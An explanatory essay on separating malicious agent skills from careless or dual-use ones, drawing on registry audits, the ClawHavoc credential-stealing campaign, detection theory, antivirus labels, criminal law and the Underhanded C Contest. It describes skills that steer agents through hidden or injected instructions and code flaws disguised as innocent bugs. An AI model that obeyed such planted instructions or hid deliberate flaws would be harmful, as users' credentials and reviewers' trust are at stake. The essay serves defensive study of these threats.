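# Telling malicious agent skills from careless or dual-use ones

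## Agent skills and why honest and hostile ones can look alike

An agent skill is an add-on for an AI agent, a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling online services. The skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular job such as filling in PDF forms or summarising videos. Users install skills from registries, public catalogues to which almost anyone can contribute. In March 2026, ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, held 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors, according to a full copy described in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) later reported more than 64,000 skills on ClawHub and more than 1.6 million on another registry, SkillsMP.

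Some of these skills steal passwords and keys. Many more come from honest authors who handle passwords and keys badly, and plenty of sound skills need a key to work. The same operations can appear in all three kinds, so reviewers have to infer the author's intent from other evidence.

### What a skill contains and whose privileges it uses

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published standard for the format, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a short description and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. The author may add scripts, reference documents and templates. An agent loads this material in stages, starting with the name and description of every installed skill at start-up. When a task fits one of the descriptions, the agent loads that skill's full SKILL.md, and it opens the other files only as the task requires. Li and colleagues found executable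 code in 44.3% of ClawHub skills, and the rest contained only natural language.

Installing a skill means putting its folder where the agent looks for skills. The agent reads SKILL.md each time it uses the skill and may run any setup command the author wrote there, but it does not automatically run a bundled installer script. It runs the skill's scripts on the user's machine with the user's privileges, and adds whatever they print to the model's context, the text the model is working from.

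*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement ambient authority, an older term from computer security. A skill inherits access to everything the agent's own process can reach, including configuration files, stored credentials and the network, and the user does not authorise access to each credential separately. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

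Skills and ordinary software libraries both run with the privileges of the program that uses them, but they differ in who decides how they are used. A developer writes each call to a library and can review it, whereas an agent decides when to use a skill and composes the command, partly from web pages or emails that a stranger may have written. The prose in a skill also matters more than the prose in a library's manual, because a sentence in SKILL.md can lead the agent to run a command without a person acting on it first.

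The other common way to extend an agent is a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a running program that offers the agent a declared list of tools through a standard interface. Chen and colleagues contrast skills with such protocols, which place an authorisation layer between the agent and each call. The difference is one of degree, because many people run MCP servers on their own computers, and a local server is a program with the user's privileges.

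### One skill, three explanations

A skill that provides weather forecasts might include a script that reads an API key from an environment variable and then sends a web request. An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer to an online service, and an environment variable is a named setting that the operating system passes to programs. At least three explanations of the author's intent fit the script's behaviour.

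A skill may be built to steal credentials. *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the security company Koi, describes a ClawHub skill that posed as a weather tool, read the agent's credentials file and sent the contents to an outside address. *ClawHavoc* by Antiy, a Chinese security company, adds that the skill posed as an assistant that fetched forecasts from a public weather site and emailed them to the user.

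It may instead be a mistake. The author may have added a line that prints each request in full, including the key, to find out why requests were failing, then forgotten to delete it before publishing. The line sends nothing to the author, but it puts the key in the model's context, where hostile text in a later web page could induce the agent to reveal it.

Or the skill may be an integration that works as described. The author explains in SKILL.md that it needs a key from a named weather service, and the script sends the key only to that service. The key has to leave the machine because the service rejects requests without it.

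| Fact about the skill | Theft | Careless log | Open integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a key from the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sends a web request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Key leaves the machine in normal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where the key goes | An address unrelated to forecasts | The weather service, and the printed output | The weather service |
| Which secrets the script reads | Often more than the weather key | The weather key | The weather key |
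| What SKILL.md discloses | The forecast only | The request, but not the log | The request and the key |

The top three rows are what a simple scanner detects, and they don't help tell the accounts apart. The destination, the range of secrets and the match with the stated purpose do, but even these can fail. If the careless author had sent the debugging log to their own error-reporting server, the key would have gone to an address unrelated to weather, without disclosure. A reviewer would then need further evidence, such as signs of deliberate concealment, before calling it theft.

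Chen and colleagues drew 17,022 skills from SkillsMP, picked out 3,156 that seemed to expose credentials, and ran those with fake keys in a sandbox, an isolated and monitored environment. Of these, 1,099 consistently sent out a credential during normal use but resisted the researchers' attempts to extract one with planted instructions. The sandbox results did not show whether a transfer was authorised or a theft, so three reviewers compared each one with the skill's documentation. They judged 907 skills benign because the author had declared the transfer and the skill needed it to function. They labelled another 181 vulnerable, meaning careless, and 11 malicious.

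Comparing each skill with its stated purpose cleared most of the honest integrations, but among the skills that remained, careless authors outnumbered thieves by sixteen to one. Reviewers had to use judgement to tell them apart. They agreed closely across the 1,427 skills they examined, with a mean Cohen's kappa (which measures agreement beyond chance) of 0.88. But the researchers call the classification of intent inherently subjective, and reviewers who read the same documentation can share the same wrong impression.

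Looking for two suspicious capabilities together does not help much either in telling malicious skills from honest ones. Li and colleagues examined 264 skills with exploitable coding flaws, in a study that screened for signs of malice to focus on honest mistakes. In 46% of these skills, the same code both read a secret and used the network.

### What carelessness looks like in practice

The best-known survey of such flaws comes from Snyk, a company that sells security products. Snyk (2026) first published the audit on 5 February 2026, and Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues reported the full results in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. They scanned 3,984 skills using fixed rules and language models acting as judges, then checked flagged skills by hand. Their recommendations include Snyk's own scanner, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem appearing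 large.

Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads, which is 1.9% of the skills. At least one finding in a category Snyk rates critical (prompt injection, malicious code or suspicious downloads) appeared in 534 skills (13.4%), and 1,467 (36.8%) had a finding at another severity level. These two groups may overlap, so their counts should not be added. Every confirmed malicious skill also triggered critical detectors, which leaves 458 skills that had a critical finding but were not confirmed malicious. Some of these may be unconfirmed attacks, but the 13.4% figure is not a count of malicious skills.

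Poor handling of credentials was one of the more common faults. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) counted 283 such skills, or 7.1% of ClawHub, separately from the malware Snyk had reported a day earlier. These skills typically have the agent repeat an API key in its output, put a password in a command, or ask the user to paste a secret into the conversation. In 34 ClawHub skills, the author had left hard-coded keys in the published files, where anyone could copy them.

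Unvetted downloads are harder to interpret. About 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetched code or instructions from an outside address at run time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one that runs every few hours and replaces its own instructions with a new copy from its operator's website. An honest operator might see this as a convenient way to update the skill, but it also lets whoever controls the website change what every user's agent does after any review has finished.

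Malicious skills can have the same flaws as honest ones. Among the confirmed malicious skills, 63% also mishandled credentials and 32% contained hard-coded secrets, some of which the attackers used to log in to the servers that received stolen data. A key left in a script could therefore be a beginner's mistake or part of an attack.

Estimates of how common carelessness is depend heavily on what researchers count. Chen and colleagues attributed 1,007 of 1,371 issues in careless skills to debugging output and similar exposure. Those 1,007 issues were spread over 352 skills, about 2% of their sample. Li and colleagues searched ClawHub's code for the same fault and flagged 433 skills with credential evidence near a print command. They read all 433 and found that only 22 printed a real secret. The others printed things like a key's name, a masked preview or a server address. Sampling suggested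 about 125 more leaks among weaker matches, which would bring the total to only 0.3% of the registry. Both results could be right, because the registries differ and running a skill exposes secrets that do not appear in its text.

It is still unclear whether AI-written skills are adding to the number of careless ones. Chen and colleagues found references to AI coding assistants in the development history of 72% of the skills with hard-coded credentials (77 of 107), and they infer that coding tools are spreading insecure habits. But they give no corresponding share for skills without hard-coded credentials. If that share were also 72%, the figure would be no evidence that the assistants contribute to the problem. Antiy thought that attackers had probably used AI too, to generate the long, polished documentation of many malicious skills, so fluent documentation is poor evidence of good faith.

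### The ClawHavoc campaign

Attackers began targeting skill users on a large scale in late January 2026. Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, found 341 malicious ones and traced 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools and the like. In the documentation, the attackers told users to first install a "prerequisite" program, which was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Antiy reports that publishing on ClawHub at the time required only a GitHub account at least a week old.

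The disguise worked partly because honest skills contain similar instructions. Li and colleagues estimate that about 910 ClawHub skills have a risky installation command in SKILL.md, such as one that downloads a script and runs it unseen, while about 40 have one in a separate installer.

Counts of the malicious skills vary considerably. Koi had raised its total to 824 by 16 February, when the registry had grown past 10,700 skills. Antiy had already counted at least 1,184 packages by 5 February, but it searched ClawHub's whole history, including packages the registry had taken down. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the newest figure, reported in November from research by the security company Acronis. The article does not link those skills to ClawHavoc.

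Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary partly because studies use different counting rules, though that may not explain all of the variation. Koi and Snyk examined the same registry within days of each other, but Koi's results imply that 12% of skills were malicious, compared with 2% for Snyk's. A large number of malicious skills also doesn't mean a large number of attackers. Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious skills from public sources, and 81% of them came from two accounts.

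### Three verdicts and two kinds of error

Scanners and registries usually reduce their findings to a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. For the weather skill, the open integration deserves "clean" and the theft "malicious". The careless log, if anyone notices it, will probably get "suspicious", which is also the label for skills the reviewer could not decide about. The author cannot tell from that label whether the reviewer has found a bug or suspects a crime. Dual-use skills also get this label. For example, a tool for testing a network's defences is dangerous by design, though its author may have described it honestly.

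One possible error is missing an attack. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reported in late November 2026 that a malicious copy of a popular skill had passed three security scans and was still available on the registry skills.sh. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), 487 public code repositories still carried the same malware on 26 November.

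The opposite error is to accuse an honest author, who may lose a listing and a reputation over a forgotten print command. This error is easy to make on a large scale. When Guo and colleagues tested security tools built for other purposes on 4,000 benign skills, the worst result was 3,979 false alarms.

Catching more malicious skills tends to mean falsely accusing more honest ones, and because real attacks are rare, the false accusations can far outnumber the attacks caught. A scanner that labelled every credential transfer malicious would have caught all 11 skills that stole credentials among the 1,099 that Chen and colleagues reviewed, but it would also have falsely accused the other 1,088. More specific signs of malice produce fewer false alarms, but they still need checking. Among the 315 skills in which Li and colleagues had confirmed a coding flaw, 13 matched an automatic test for signs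 of malware, such as hidden text or disguised code, but manual review upheld none of the matches.

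## What counts as malicious intent in code

Four studies from 2026 define "malicious" skills differently. Their definitions agree about an ordinary credential thief but diverge on harder cases. Two such cases are useful for comparing them: the weather skill whose author forgot to delete a line that prints the key, and a skill that openly offers to break into computer networks so that their owners can find the weak points.

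### Four definitions

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for malicious intent. First, the skill must show at least one of six behaviours: stealing credentials, sending sensitive data out, downloading and running outside code, taking more privileges than its stated function needs, manipulating the agent, or doing things a reader could not infer from its description. Second, the implementation must point to "intentional abuse rather than an incidental bug".

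The second condition is the main way to tell malicious skills from honest ones, because many honest skills also download and run outside code. But the researchers give no general test for intention. Instead, two of them read each suspect skill's code and activity logs, compared its behaviour with its documentation, and rated their confidence from 1 (uncertain) to 3 (definite). They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both gave it at least a 2.

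The researchers also treat the number of faults in a skill as a sign of intent. The malicious skills contained four on average, which they regard as inconsistent with accident. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study excluded careless skills and so had no comparison group to show how many faults an honest but hurried author leaves behind.

Under this definition, the weather skill is not malicious, because its leak is accidental. The break-in tool is not malicious either, provided it does only what its author describes. Most of the skills that were flagged in the researchers' sandbox but not confirmed as malicious were benign security tools, including penetration-testing utilities, which test a system's defences by attacking them.

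Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, measure three things separately for each skill. "Threat" means evidence of malicious intent. "Attack surface" is the list of capabilities the skill's files suggest it has, such as running shell commands or reading credentials. "Risk" is the severity of the resulting exposure, on a scale from zero to ten. Each finding counts towards threat or risk but never both, and a long list of capabilities does not raise the threat score.

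This scheme handles carelessness well. The weather skill would get a benign threat verdict, but the printed key could still appear as a risk finding. The skill's exposure score might still be low, because that score reflects how far a skill can reach, not how carelessly someone wrote it.

Counting the break-in tool as a threat stretches the study's own definition, which concerns malicious intent, because a person who publishes an attack tool under an honest description may mean its users no harm. Offensive tools make up the largest group of threats in the study, although Pandey and colleagues call such material "dual-use by construction" and regard its presence on a registry as a question of policy. The verdicts come from a language model's scores, with cut-offs at 0.50 for suspicious and 0.70 for malicious, and the researchers caution that these verdicts are not findings of fact.

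*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) says that whether to trust a skill depends on how its declared purpose, the authority it requests, and the context in which the agent works fit together, so the code alone cannot settle the question. Some of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the rest for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners ClawHub uses, so they are partly explaining their own organisations' practice.

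In one of their examples, a skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using a login session already open on the machine. NVIDIA's scanner gave it the highest possible risk score, but the registry gave it a clean verdict because it describes what it does. A remote control for a television device received a suspicious verdict even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. It could also accept commands through the messaging service Telegram, which the documentation did not make clear. Koc and colleagues describe "suspicious" as advice to review a skill before trusting it, not an accusation of abuse. The careless weather skill would presumably also be rated suspicious if the leak were detected.

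A skill can be labelled malicious even when it is open about what it does. The registry gave that label to a browser-automation skill that openly promoted ways around CAPTCHAs and other anti-bot defences. Koc and colleagues accept that the person who installs this skill may not be its victim, but argue that a registry can still reasonably refuse to distribute something whose declared purpose is abusive. It can be hard to decide which purposes are abusive. A network-testing tool also defeats other people's defences, and its legitimacy depends on whether the network's owner has agreed, which no registry can determine in advance.

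In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) call a skill malicious when its behaviour would harm the installing user, the user's environment or the agent's intended operation. They put offensive and dual-use skills in a separate class, unless those skills attack the user or the agent.

The reviewers had four classes: clearly malicious, hidden malicious, offensive or dual-use, and false alarm. The break-in tool has an obvious place among these, but the weather skill does not. Read literally, the definition covers a careless leak, since exposing a key harms the user. But Etteib and colleagues also write that malicious skills pursue theft, hijacking or a lasting foothold, and a forgotten print command serves none of these purposes. A reviewer would probably have called the weather skill a false alarm, and the results would not have included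 the bug.

| Definition | Weather skill that prints its key | Openly described break-in tool |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Not malicious | Not malicious if it does only what it describes |
| Pandey and colleagues | No threat, though perhaps a risk finding | Often a threat |
| Koc and colleagues | Suspicious, if anyone notices | Depends on the declared use, and can be malicious |
| Etteib and colleagues | No class of its own, so probably a false alarm | Offensive or dual-use |

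The definition of malicious intent can greatly change a detector's apparent accuracy. Etteib and colleagues reviewed 359 skills that their detector had flagged and reached a decision on 238 of them: 131 malicious, 80 offensive or dual-use, and 27 false alarms. The detector's precision is 83% if the offensive and dual-use skills are left out, 89% if they count as correct detections, and 55% if they count as mistakes. The reviewers could not agree on the other 121 skills, about a third of the total. The researchers call the boundary "genuinely ambiguous" for offensive tools and acknowledge that stricter or more lenient reviewers would have produced a different figure.

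### Why no scanner can predict all behaviour

Even with an agreed definition, no scanner could apply it perfectly to every possible program. The classic proof concerns computer viruses, which Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined as programs that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of themselves. This definition describes behaviour and does not require harm. Cohen's example of a benign virus compressed other programs to save disk space, and asked the user's permission first.

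The proof works by contradiction. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D, which takes any program and correctly returns "virus" or "not a virus". An opponent can then write a program C that contains a copy of D and behaves as follows:

1. C runs D on C itself.
2. If D returns "virus", C infects nothing.
3. If D returns "not a virus", C infects another program.

Suppose a program C runs a virus detector D on itself and spreads only if D returns "not a virus". If D returns "virus", C never spreads, so it is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", C spreads, so it is one. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist. *Cure of Computer Viruses* makes the same argument with a short program named "contradictory-virus".

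The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice had already proved a more general result in 1953. His theorem covers any property that concerns what a program computes rather than how its text looks, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The same reasoning applies to behaviour that skill reviewers care about, such as stealing a user's key. For any program P, someone could write a new program that first runs P without network access and then sends the user's key to a stranger. The new program sends the key only if P finishes, so a perfect detector of key-stealing would also reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

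3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs Cohen's theorem with a later one on undetectable viruses. David Chess and Steve White proved that no program can detect certain viruses without also flagging innocent programs, even if it targets only one such virus and analysts have a copy and understand it completely. The virus in their proof rewrites itself as it spreads. For any detector, one possible version of the virus runs that detector on itself and spreads only if the detector clears it, much as C does.

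These theorems rule out a detector that is right about every possible program, but not more limited safeguards. A scanner can be right about nearly all the programs that people actually publish and return "unknown" for the rest. It can also flag everything that might send a key out, though this produces many false alarms. A registry can refuse skills that are too tangled to analyse. The software that hosts the agent can block a forbidden transfer as it happens, without having predicted it.

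In practice, Cohen's and Rice's theorems don't get in the way of reviewing most skills. A competent reviewer can read a short weather script and see where the key goes. The prose in SKILL.md is harder to assess because its effect depends on which model reads it, what the user has asked for and what else is in the model's context. The same sentence may lead one agent to run a command and another to ask for permission.

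### Why full knowledge of behaviour does not settle intent

Even a reviewer who knew everything a skill would ever do, on every machine and with every model, could still be unsure why the author wrote it that way.

Suppose two authors publish identical weather skills that send error reports, including the user's key, to the author's own server. One author has not noticed that the reports include the key, while the other wants the key and is using the reports as a cover. A scanner that looks only at the files must classify both skills the same way, so if it has to choose between "careless" and "malicious", it will be wrong about one of them.

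More computing power would not help, because the files don't contain the missing fact. This limit differs from the one Cohen and Rice established. Their theorems depend on the full range of possible programs, including ones built to defeat the detector, but this limit applies even if the two weather skills are ten lines long and easy to understand.

It does not follow that code carries no information about intent. Some features are much more common in the work of thieves than in the work of careless authors, and a reviewer can use them to estimate probabilities. The standard rule for this is Bayes' theorem, which in its simplest form is:

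odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often malicious skills show the feature, divided by how often careless skills show it.

Careless skills can far outnumber malicious ones. Chen and colleagues found 181 careless skills and 11 malicious ones. If a feature is equally common in both groups, the chance that a skill showing it is malicious stays at 11 in 192, or about 6%. If the feature is fifty times as common among the malicious skills, the odds become 550 to 181, or about three to one, and the chance rises to 75%. A reviewer who relied on that feature would still wrongly accuse about one honest author for every three malicious ones.

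Evidence from outside the files can distinguish a malicious author from a careless one, even when their skills are identical. The malicious author may have published ten other skills under different names that all report to the same server, or may have logged in somewhere with a stolen key. The careless author may fix the bug within an hour of hearing about it. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a malicious author can also apologise and publish a fix.

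Koc and colleagues suggest that human reviewers of disputed skills could record the declared purpose, the observed behaviour, the places data goes and any signs of hidden instructions as separate facts, and that a registry could derive its verdict from those. A later reader who disagreed with the verdict would still have the facts.

### Unwanted, vulnerable and risky software

Antivirus companies have long had to label programs that users may not want but that fall short of malware. In their published criteria, they mostly classify a program by what it can do, whether it tells the user, and whether the user can stop it, rather than by intent.

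*How Microsoft identifies malware and potentially unwanted applications* defines malware as code that compromises user security, and describes several other classes of software. "Unwanted software" takes choice or control away from the user, for example by failing to give prominent notice of what it does, installing other programs without consent, or sending out the user's data without notice and consent. "Potentially unwanted applications", or PUAs, include programs that show advertising, bundle other companies' software or collect data for market research. Microsoft states that PUAs are not malware. "Vulnerable software" has security flaws, which may come from unintentional coding errors or poor design.

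The last of these classes fits the careless weather skill, and a scale of clean, suspicious or malicious has no equivalent. But if the author had sent the debugging log to their own server, the skill would also break Microsoft's rule about notice and consent, and could count as unwanted software whatever the author intended.

Microsoft is harsher on the break-in tool. It lists "hacktool" as a type of malware and defines it as a tool that "can be used to gain unauthorized access to your device". The test is what the tool makes possible, regardless of whether its description is honest or its customer is legitimate.

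F-Secure, a Finnish security company, also assigns each program a type based on what it can do, but it classes hack-tools as potentially unwanted applications and reserves the "harmful" category for programs such as ransomware. So two established vendors can agree on what a tool does and still disagree on whether to call it malware.

F-Secure also has a type for ordinary applications that introduce a security risk "if misused". Other companies, including Kaspersky, use the word "riskware" for legitimate programs that attackers can misuse, such as tools for controlling a computer remotely. The term suits many skills, because the shell access and stored passwords that make an agent useful also make it easy to misuse.

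ESET's *Machine learning protection* is unusual in mentioning intent. It describes a potentially unwanted application as software whose intent is "not unequivocally malicious". This wording makes the uncertainty clear, but it defines the class by doubt about intent rather than by what the software does. A user who sees the label cannot tell whether the analyst found something mildly annoying or possible theft.

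Some criteria depend on other people's opinions. Malwarebytes' *PUP Reconsideration Information* includes mostly negative user feedback among its grounds for calling a program potentially unwanted, along with scare tactics and difficulty uninstalling. One of Microsoft's categories of potentially unwanted application is "poor industry reputation", for programs that other trusted security companies already detect. Reputation can reveal problems that no single scan would, but it can also spread an error if one vendor treats another's false positive as evidence. Malwarebytes acknowledges that it sometimes mislabels programs and invites publishers to request a review.

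Context can also change a label. Microsoft treats cryptocurrency-mining and torrent software as potentially unwanted only on business networks. The software is the same as at home, but an employer has not agreed to let its machines be used for either activity. Koc and colleagues take a similar view, that trust in a skill depends on where it is used and for what purpose.

Microsoft's scheme also considers concealment. It classes an "obfuscator", which hides its code and purpose to make detection harder, as malware. It classes "evasion software", which tries to escape detection by security products or behaves differently when they are present, as a PUA. Agent skills can conceal prose as well as code. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) follows an analysis of 35,878 skills submitted to that malware-checking service.

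Middle categories help registries warn users without accusing the author. They work best when the warning includes a reason. "Contains a flaw that exposes your key" and "designed to attack networks; use only with the owner's permission" would both be more useful to a user than "suspicious", and fairer to the author.

### How criminal law treats dual-use tools

Courts face the same problem, and a conviction can mean prison. Unlike a scanner, a court can examine the developer's messages, customers and advertising. Lawmakers have still disagreed about how much weight to give a tool's design and how much to give its developer's state of mind.

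The main international text is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Article 6 requires member states to make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access to a computer or the interception of data. For a conviction, the person must also act intentionally and without right, and must intend that someone use the program to commit such an offence. A separate paragraph excludes work done for other purposes, such as authorised testing.

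The drafters explained the word "primarily" in a report published with the treaty. They considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors would find this almost impossible to prove. They also considered covering every tool, even those with a lawful origin, but guilt would then have depended entirely on the defendant's intention. They chose "primarily" as a compromise and expected it to exclude most dual-use devices. Countries may opt out of much of the article, but not of the ban on selling or distributing stolen passwords and access codes.

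Under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, in force since 2008, liability depends on what the defendant had in mind rather than what the tool was designed to do. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply an "article", which includes any program or data in electronic form, intending that someone use it for computer crime. It is also an offence to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way, even without wanting this to happen. A third offence covers obtaining an article in order to commit such a crime or to supply it for one.

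The second of these offences worries security researchers most. Anyone who publishes a powerful attack tool might expect someone to misuse it, and the Act neither defines "likely" nor exempts security testing. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, narrows the risk somewhat, though it does not bind courts. It directs prosecutors to consider whether the maker developed the tool solely for computer crime, whether legitimate businesses sell it openly, and whether many people use it lawfully. The tool's design and market thus become evidence of what the maker believed.

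German law defines the offence by the program's purpose. Section 202c of the Criminal Code, in force since 2007, punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by producing, obtaining or distributing computer programs "whose purpose" is such an offence. Critics objected that programs have no purposes of their own, and that security testers use the same tools as criminals. A university lecturer and the head of a security-testing company were among those who challenged the provision in the Federal Constitutional Court.

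In May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints, reasoning that the law did not put their work at risk of prosecution. The court explained that a program falls under the section only if someone developed or modified it intending it to be used to commit these offences, and if there is also some outward sign of that intention. Being suitable for crime is not enough, so ordinary dual-use tools fall outside the section. The outward sign may be the form of the program itself, or marketing that clearly aims at illegal use.

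The court dealt separately with testers who obtain real malware to see whether a client's defences can stop it. The malware may well meet the definition. But because the client has agreed to the test, the tester is not preparing an offence and so lacks the intent the section requires.

Each system would therefore apply a different test to the openly described break-in skill. Under the treaty, a prosecutor would have to show that its author designed it mainly for crime and meant someone to use it that way. In Britain, evidence that the author expected criminals to use it could be enough. In Germany, the description in SKILL.md might decide the case. "Test your own network" would be evidence against a criminal purpose, while "get into your ex-partner's email" would be strong evidence of one. A thief could still write "test your own network" on a tool meant for breaking into other people's email,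 and the court would then have to look at how the author promoted it elsewhere.

These laws protect anyone whose computer the tool might attack, whereas Etteib and colleagues are mainly concerned with the person who installs a skill. An author could therefore commit a crime by distributing a skill that never harms its user, even though the skill would not be malicious under Etteib and colleagues' definition. Whoever wrote the careless weather skill has committed none of these offences, because they did not intend a crime or believe one was likely.

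## Contests in writing harmful code that looks like a mistake

In the Underhanded C Contest, which ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015, programmers competed to write harmful code that would pass for an honest mistake. Each entry was a short C program that did an ordinary job while hiding a specified harm. Entrants also tried to leave themselves an innocent explanation in case anyone found the flaw. Every entrant had admitted in advance that the harm was deliberate, whereas reviewers of real software rarely learn for certain what an author intended.

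### How the contest worked

Scott Craver, a professor of information security at Binghamton University in New York State, founded the Underhanded C Contest. In the contest's *FAQ*, he explains that he took the idea from Daniel Horn's Obfuscated V Contest of 2004, in which entrants wrote vote-counting programs that miscounted on election day. He was impressed that such a simple program could fail on only one day, so that tests on any other day would miss the fault. He also knew of real software flaws that someone may have introduced on purpose, and wanted to find out what made such tactics possible. He thought the contest showed the need for "more code review, not less", and denied that it was an argument against open-source software.

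Each year Craver set entrants to the Underhanded C Contest a programming task and a harm their code had to cause. In the 2007 contest (Underhanded C Contest, 2007), they had to encrypt files with a strong, standard cipher while leaving a small fraction, at most 1%, weak enough for an adversary to crack. In the 2014 contest, announced in *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* (Craver, 2014), they had to write a program that searched a social network's messages for the government and secretly told outsiders who was under surveillance.

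Entrants put their explanation of the trick in a separate file so that the judges could first read the program without it. Short, readable programs scored higher because hiding something in them is harder. The judges also preferred flaws that an attacker could trigger easily but that rarely appeared by accident. A mistake that fooled the eye counted as much as one that exploited a technical quirk of C. An entry scored higher if its flaw, once discovered, was "plausibly deniable as an innocent programming error". Craver considered this especially important in 2014, because a real programmer who leaked a secret surveillance order on purpose would be in serious trouble.

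Obfuscation contests reward the opposite quality. Entrants to the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose next round opens on 8 December 2026 (IOCCC, 2026), deliberately write programs that are strange and hard to read. A reviewer can see at once that such a program is odd, even without working out what it does. Someone who writes an underhanded program instead hopes the reviewer will read it, understand it and approve it.

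### Three winning programs

The 2008 contest drew more than 100 entries. Entrants had to write a program that blacked out a rectangle in an image, as a government office might before releasing a document, but still allowed someone to recover what was underneath. John Meacham's winning program produced a rectangle that looked completely black. It erased the original brightness values, but the way the file recorded them left a trace of how bright each hidden spot had been. A reviewer could well accept this as an oversight, because the 55-line program removed the picture in the most obvious way and the result looked right on screen.

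In 2009, entrants had to write a program that processed an airline's luggage records but let an angry employee sabotage a passenger's record by typing something in the comments field. Sam Blackburn's winning program included a filter that masked swear words. Because of a punctuation slip in the filter's word list, one particular swear word overran the space set aside for comments and marked the record for deletion. Anyone might make such a slip. The employee also had an excuse, because someone could swear in a comment without knowing that it would delete anything.

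The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative sponsored the 2015 Underhanded C Contest. In the contest's scenario, two countries had agreed to destroy nuclear warheads, and inspectors needed a program that would compare a warhead's radiation with a reference measurement and answer only "yes" or "no", so that neither country learned the other's secrets. According to *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016), Linus Åkesson won with a program that could accept a fake warhead with most of its nuclear material missing. Two parts of the program used different formats for the numbers they exchanged, which distorted the measurements and made very different quantities look similar. The rest was a standard comparison method in about 60 lines, and Craver found nothing else in it even slightly suspicious. In *Faking Fissile Material*, Åkesson (2016) described the aim of the contest as covert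 behaviour that "can plausibly be explained away as a bug".

The judges' criticisms of other entries suggest what makes an experienced reader suspicious. About a third of the 2015 entries relied on calculations with undefined results, such as zero divided by zero. Most of these missed the shortlist, in some cases because C programmers are wary of any unchecked division and would look more closely. The judges also marked down code that was more elaborate than it needed to be. In 2013 one entrant hid an instruction in what looked like a comment, a note that the computer ignores. Craver thought anyone who noticed it would immediately see that it was intentional. The way an author hides a flaw can therefore be evidence of intent.

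Clumsy code is poor evidence of good faith. Craver praised a 2009 runner-up whose code was just amateurish enough for its bug to look like "a sophomoric mistake rather than an intentional backdoor", which is a hidden way into a system or around its protections.

### How much ordinary precautions would catch

Many of these tricks depend on errors that programmers make anyway, which existing tools are designed to find. David A. Wheeler tested this idea in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (2020), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. He had asked for the full set of Underhanded C entries but had not received it, so he used 40 programs from Horn's vote-counting contest, "Obfuscated V". Despite the contest's name, its entries were meant to look correct. Wheeler wrote two of the 40 programs himself.

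Wheeler found that 25 of the 40 fell into five groups:

| Technique | Programs | Precaution aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing macros, which replace one piece of text with another before the program is built | 9 | Strict limits on macros |
| Confusing characters that look alike, such as a letter and a digit | 7 | A ban on easily confused names |
| Reading or writing outside the intended area of memory | 5 | A tool that detects memory errors while the program runs |
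| Hiding working code in what looks like a comment | 2 | Coloured text in the editor and automatic reformatting |
| Confusing the symbol that sets a value with the one that compares two values | 2 | Compiler warnings |

A compiler, which turns source code into a program, can warn about many suspicious constructions besides the one in the table. Wheeler concluded that the five precautions would between them catch 30 of the 40 programs (75%). A compiler warning should have caught another, but the compiler had a bug, which he reported. He judged that six of the remaining nine would look suspicious to a human reviewer, which left three programs (7.5%) that would get past both the precautions and the reviewer.

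Wheeler notes that good tests could also expose all the entries that miscounted votes regardless of the date. Those that failed only on election day would be harder to catch, unless a tester thought to change the date.

The 75% figure is probably too optimistic for new attacks. Wheeler acknowledges that he chose the five precautions after studying the programs, and says he only wanted to show that a few simple measures could often work. He ran the compiler on every program, but estimated what the memory checker would find from how it works. An attacker who knew which precautions a reviewer used could also write code that evades them.

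Wheeler did not run the precautions on honest programs, so he has no matching figure for false alarms, which could be common. He cites work by Les Hatton, who applied an earlier edition of MISRA C, a set of rules for safety-critical programs, to real code and found that far too few of the violations were genuine faults. Even a correct warning would not identify an attacker, because the same warning appears whether the author made a mistake or planted the flaw deliberately.

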